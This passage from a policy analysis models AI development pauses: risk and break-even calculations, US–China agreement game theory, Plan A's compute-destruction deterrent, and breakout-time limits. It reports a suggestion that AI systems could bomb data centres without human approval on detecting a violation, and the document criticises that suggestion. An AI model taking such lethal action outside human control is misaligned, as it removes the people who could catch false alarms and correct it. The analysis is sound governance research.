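Compute growth makes this possible. After a year the developer has four times as many chips, so it can do the original amount of capability research with 12.5 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent. The remaining 87.5 per cent can stay on safety. The extra chips then go into safety instead of faster progress, which is the reverse of the overhang that Belrose fears. This works only if someone can hold the developer to the old pace when it could go much faster.

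Learn-then-replay keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in his full-speed scenario. At his assumed productivity it is 2 per cent, but it would be 9 per cent if the developer returned to the usual 5 per cent safety share after the first year, so the work done after the pause also matters.

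Customers would have no AI services for 30 months. They would lose all of the services' value over two years but only 13 per cent over five, because growth makes the later years worth so much more. Gan assumes that compute would keep growing even without customers' money.

Customers lose less under a version that stops development for 7.5 months, then gives 21 per cent of compute to capabilities, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Their loss is about 4 per cent of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this version also leaves an 8 per cent risk. If it were any less productive, the risk would exceed the ceiling.

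The 8 per cent figures aren't comparable with the 29 per cent for a unilateral pause or the 41 per cent for compute floors, because they come from a calculation in which the rival limits delay to 12 months but poses no danger of its own. Learn-then-replay also depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of those lessons became useless as capabilities grew, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

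### The break-even test

Gan's figures all leave out the risk that enforcing a mutual pause could start a war, create a police state or make the pause last longer than anyone intended, so they are too favourable to any pause that depends on force. Barnett and Scher do consider war and dictatorship, but rate these risks only as low, medium or high.

A softer measure is the better choice if the risk reduction it gives up is smaller than the enforcement hazard it avoids. Let *s* be the chance of an AI catastrophe under the softer measure, *h* the chance under a hard pause, and *x* the chance that enforcing the hard pause causes a catastrophe of its own. For simplicity, suppose that the softer measure has no enforcement hazard and that the two kinds of catastrophe are independent. The world gets through the softer measure with probability 1 − *s*, and through the hard pause with probability (1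 − *h*)(1 − *x*). The softer measure wins when

*x* > (*s* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Compute floors leave a 41 per cent risk and a 12-month mutual pause leaves 27 per cent, so the floors win if *x* is more than 0.14 / 0.73, or 19 per cent. This is higher than the simple difference of 14 points because an enforcement catastrophe changes the outcome only where AI would not have caused one anyway. The same calculation gives these break-even points, on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger:

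| Softer measure | Enforcement hazard at which it beats a 12-month hard pause | Enforcement hazard at which it beats a 24-month hard pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 3% | 24% |
| Compute floors | 19% | 37% |
| Safety floor taken from customers | 41% | 54% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, all chips serve customers | 60% | 69% |

Even a small chance of war would make a one-year hard pause worse than a well-run unilateral pause. A two-year hard pause compares much better with softer measures, and someone who preferred compute floors to it only because they feared enforcement would have to think enforcement extremely dangerous.

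The hard pause might also collapse. Suppose it either holds for 24 months or fails immediately and leaves both countries racing. Compute floors could fail too, but if they held, they would reduce risk more than a hard pause with less than about a 53 per cent chance of holding, even with no enforcement hazard.

The test also has to account for how bad each catastrophe would be. The catastrophe Gan considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI. A war over data centres could kill enormous numbers of people but leave survivors who could rebuild. For someone who considers such a war a tenth as bad, even a certain war would count as only 10 points of risk, less than the 14 points that compute floors give up compared with a year-long hard pause. A permanent global dictatorship might deserve nearly as much weight as losing control to AI.

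Longer enforcement is harder to justify in Gan's model, because each further year reduces risk by less while the chance of conflict or abuse continues. Extending a mutual pause from two years to three lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points, but a fourth year lowers it by only 0.8. If enforcement carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the fourth year would add more risk than it removed. Carlsmith adds that the world faces other existential dangers while it waits, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts these at roughly 0.1 per cent a year and thinks safe superintelligence might reduce them.

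A lower estimate of the danger from AI also lowers the risk worth accepting from enforcement. If a full-speed takeoff period carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the race between the two countries would carry a risk of about 28 per cent, which is the most that any pause could remove.

The critics' assumptions lead to a very different answer. Suppose alignment needs decades, so that a softer measure leaves a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe while a successful long halt leaves 10 per cent. The halt would then be worth enforcing as long as the chance that enforcement itself ended in catastrophe was below about 94 per cent (0.85 / 0.90).

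## Can rival countries slow down together without threatening force?

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, no court or police force could enforce the agreement. A country that caught the other cheating could attack, as the MIRI draft treaty allows, or it could resume its own development. An agreement is self-enforcing when the prospect of a renewed race is enough to make both countries comply. Under such an agreement, a false alarm would lead a government to restart research, which it can stop again, rather than to strike another country's data centre.

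Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival that tried to use AI to dominate the others, and fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt, much as fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack.

Rival countries can slow down together without threatening force only if both prefer mutual restraint to a race and each can detect that the other has resumed development in time to respond. The country that detects this must also want to resume development itself. It may not, because a government that expects the race to end in catastrophe has little reason to rejoin it.

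Rivals have limited their weapons before, but such agreements are rare. Gan cites research that attributes this to the openness they require, since a country that proves its compliance may also expose its secrets. These agreements can also end abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the American–Russian START treaties held for decades before they broke down over Ukraine in 2023, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

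### What the countries could promise

Amodei's proposals for international agreements range from a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI that improves itself in between.

Stricter agreements would remove more of the danger, but they would also give countries more to gain by cheating. Suppose two countries agree not to let AI help anyone make biological weapons. Breaking that agreement would be dreadful, but it wouldn't put the cheating country ahead in AI research. Under a limit on the pace of AI development, a country that cheats gains the difference between the permitted pace and its actual one. Under a full pause, its rival makes no progress, so all of its secret progress is a gain over that rival.

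A more ambitious agreement can be easier to verify than a modest one. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run checks without revealing secrets. Detailed rules for AI on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would be much harder to verify. A ban on one military use of AI could therefore be easier to sign than a limit on training, but harder to check.

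### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of a joint slowdown. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the reasoning as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

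| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

During the pause, very large numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The economy would still roughly double every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor.

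Under the agreement, both countries would first declare their compute, jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through power use and sales records. They would then move the chips into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the plan, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop.

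Frontier AI companies would also publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while customers' conversations would stay private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says this openness would help enforce any deal, because rival companies, academics and nonprofits would all be looking for violations. If full openness proved politically impossible, he would settle for several independent auditors who could check a company's answers against its records.

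Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms-control deal that lets each country take its time without fearing that the other will cut corners. But the plan still relies on a threat of destruction, because chips would keep accumulating while the countries held back.

### Why Plan A threatens to destroy chips

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how much faster those chips would make an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times as fast) and less than a day after a collapse in 2040 (about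 600 times as fast). Companies would also know of powerful algorithms that the agreement had banned, and a cheat could switch to them almost immediately.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If either country cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking its rival's home territory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that both countries would have agreed to it beforehand.

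Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Destroying both countries' data centres would also weaken China's relative position. In 2040 China would have a bit more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the older chips that both countries would keep in storage. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

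The plan needs countries to be willing to punish a cheat, but fear of retaliation could stop them, just as it keeps each side from striking in a nuclear standoff. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm, so it seems a poor choice for anyone worried about the dangers of enforcement.

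Forethought leans towards holding back chip production at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres if Plan A's threat failed. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that models that improve through new algorithms may be harder to understand than models that improve through more compute.

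### Disputes, privacy and consent

Most disagreements would fall well short of open cheating, and Plan A has no set procedure for them. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve of it, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout at and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

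A government would hesitate to give a rival power over its economy without knowing how the two would settle such disputes. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the evidence of a dangerous training run might be conflicting expert opinion. A country that depended less on AI chips might also destroy everyone's compute to gain an economic advantage. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current race.

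The same critique objects that monitoring equipment could give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. The plan would guarantee private use, in which operators do not store users' requests, on computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s would have no such guarantee. The author answered that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. These changes would remove part of the problem, but the two governments would still control the monitoring equipment and could later agree to weaken the guarantee.

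Open research could also help many more people build dangerous systems. One reader of the group's announcement feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of the algorithm, each could secretly use it and neither could trust the other to refrain, which would make their agreement harder to sustain.

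Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. The countries would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the original declarations of compute. Plan A puts the probability that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo mentions a risk of total catastrophe of about 15 per cent even if they do.

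### When keeping the promise pays

Gan's agreement game asks when two countries would keep a pause if the only answer to cheating were to restart development. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Its payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2, if the rival doesn't respond in time | 1.0 |

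Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the reasoning. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
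- Undetected breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can change this, because a country that discovers a breakout in time will resume development. Its threat to do so is credible, since it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0, rather than the 3.2 it hoped for.

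How much monitoring would be enough?

1. A cheat gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it succeeds, compared with complying, and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if its rival catches it. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent.
2. Suppose monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window lasts *w* months. The chance of discovering it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 per cent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383.
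3. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319. At that rate monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.
4. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 × *m*, which means that *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.
5. The shortest window in which the countries can afford enough monitoring is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

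A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. A leader could decide to cheat if they valued control more than Gan assumes, or wrongly believed that the monitors would see nothing. To cut the chance of success to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for. Even if they spent everything they gained from cooperating, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore gives countries a reason not to cheat, but it offers little protection against a reckless government.

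Cooperation also isn't the only stable outcome. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race in spite of the monitoring.

### Why growing compute shortens the window

The two countries stop improving their models during the pause, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But in Gan's example their chips keep doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips and covers the same gap faster:

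| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

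After two years each country has 16 times as many chips, yet the catch-up time has only halved. This is because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and in the model, extra chips don't speed up the copying.

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Changing the terms moves the date considerably:

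| Terms | Catch-up time needed | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never starts |
| A country needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |
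| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. By month 31.8, the restart is only 4.2 months away, so a country that started cheating would no longer have time to overtake its rival before the pause ended.

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's takeoff model, a 36-month mutual pause leaves 32 per cent less risk if the follower matches the leader's safety work. Applying this reduction to the game cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example if this raised the cost of monitoring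 by less than 27 per cent.

These dates depend on the chosen payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The game also treats a country as having lost once its rival surpasses its frozen models. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. If only the finish mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. But the game also understates the drawbacks of monitoring, because it leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn.

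### Less time between equals

The follower in Gan's main example is six months behind and has far less research capacity than the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If it had equal research capacity and didn't need to copy the leader's ideas, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring this faster follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could begin an agreement, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months the follower would need.

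If the countries were exactly equal, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead weren't decisive. Gan measures leads in months of full-speed progress at the start of the takeoff period. If a six-month lead is enough to win, the agreement never holds. It holds until month 5.7 if winning takes a nine-month lead, and until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead.

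This is a difficulty for Plan A, which would publish algorithms and let China nearly catch up in compute. Openness would make breakouts easier to notice, but it would also make the rivals more alike. Plan A's five-year pause is also much longer than anything Gan's example supports. In the plan's favour, chips would accumulate more slowly by then. The growth rates Forethought quotes imply compute would double about every five months in the early 2030s, but only every one to three years from 2034.

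### When resuming is too dangerous

The threat to resume development is weakest when AI is most dangerous. Gan also runs the game with the risks from his takeoff model, in which the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent over 36 months of cooperation. A leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out.

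Safety research slowly makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart racing becomes credible after 6.1 months. The shrinking window then ends cooperation at month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is lower, at 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. The agreement then lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

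A purely self-enforcing pause therefore works poorly both when governments think a race would be suicidal and when they think it would be fairly safe. The first case helps explain why Plan A adds a threat to destroy compute. That threat has a similar weakness, because a government might be unwilling to destroy its own economy, just as it would be unwilling to join a deadly race.

### A limit set in months

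One proposal from September 2026, published shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would set the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Governments would estimate this time and keep it above a minimum. The Iran deal used the same idea, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb.

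The proposal defines a dangerous system as one that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons. It sets the minimum at two to three years, mainly because AI progress is hard to predict and speeds up as models improve. If an estimate of three years turned out to be two years too high, governments would still have a year to react.

Countries could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each organisation fewer chips. According to the proposal, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might be about as safe as allowing Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could lower the limit again. A fixed limit on capability would not account for such changes. In Gan's example, the models stay the same for two years while the time to respond falls by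 half.

A long window would also make a breakout much less likely to succeed. With Gan's payoffs, countries that spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring could reduce the chance of success to 26 per cent with a two-year window and 14 per cent with a three-year window.

Getting below the proposed limit would be difficult. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so current models already break the limit. It calls for destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But weights are computer files, and a country could never be sure that its rival hadn't kept a copy. Governments would also have to agree on an estimate of breakout time that each had reasons to dispute. The proposal doesn't avoid force either, since it leaves open military action against particularly dangerous violators. Measuring a limit in months could still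 improve a gentler agreement, for instance by determining when the countries must add inspectors or stop adding chips.

### Does either government need a deal?

Plan A assumes that by 2029 China will be far enough behind to fear losing everything, and will therefore accept an enforced tie. Some critics think geopolitical changes have already removed this leverage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power may doubt that an eight-month gap could ruin it, and may not accept extraordinary foreign inspections to close the gap.

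The United States could also offer to sell China more chips in return for restraint, but this would work only if it were willing to withhold them otherwise. Forethought says that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips. Huawei's growing output also weakens the offer by giving China an alternative.

The author who replied to the critique accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more. That is plausible, though the United States would also have less to offer by then. Forethought argues that the United States has a reason to object, because the sharing of chips and algorithms that attracts China would leave China much better placed to win if the deal collapsed. Both governments may therefore want the same agreement only for a short time.

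In Gan's game, however, neither country has to pay the other to join, because both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and from saving the cost of a race. If both governments took the danger seriously, they could agree without either having leverage over the other. But Trump has rejected even a domestic slowdown, so the shared fear assumed in Gan's game doesn't yet exist.

### What the dialogue has produced

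CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The talks have produced research reports, including three on terminology, but neither institution can commit its government to anything.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warned in 2026 that neither government had put anyone clearly in charge of judging frontier AI risks. The American evaluation process created in June was voluntary, incomplete and focused on cybersecurity, and several agencies wanted to lead it. In China, responsibility was spread across ministries, security services, the army and new technical networks. Under Plan A, a delay of even a few days in deciding whether the other side had cheated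 could be fatal, and a government could hardly decide that fast without a body with the expertise and authority to do it.

After the Trump–Xi summit, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the talks limit what anyone may build, so they fall short of even the lowest rung on Amodei's ladder. The channel could still be useful if a pause followed, because a government that saw suspicious activity in a rival's data centre could ask for an explanation before restarting its own research.
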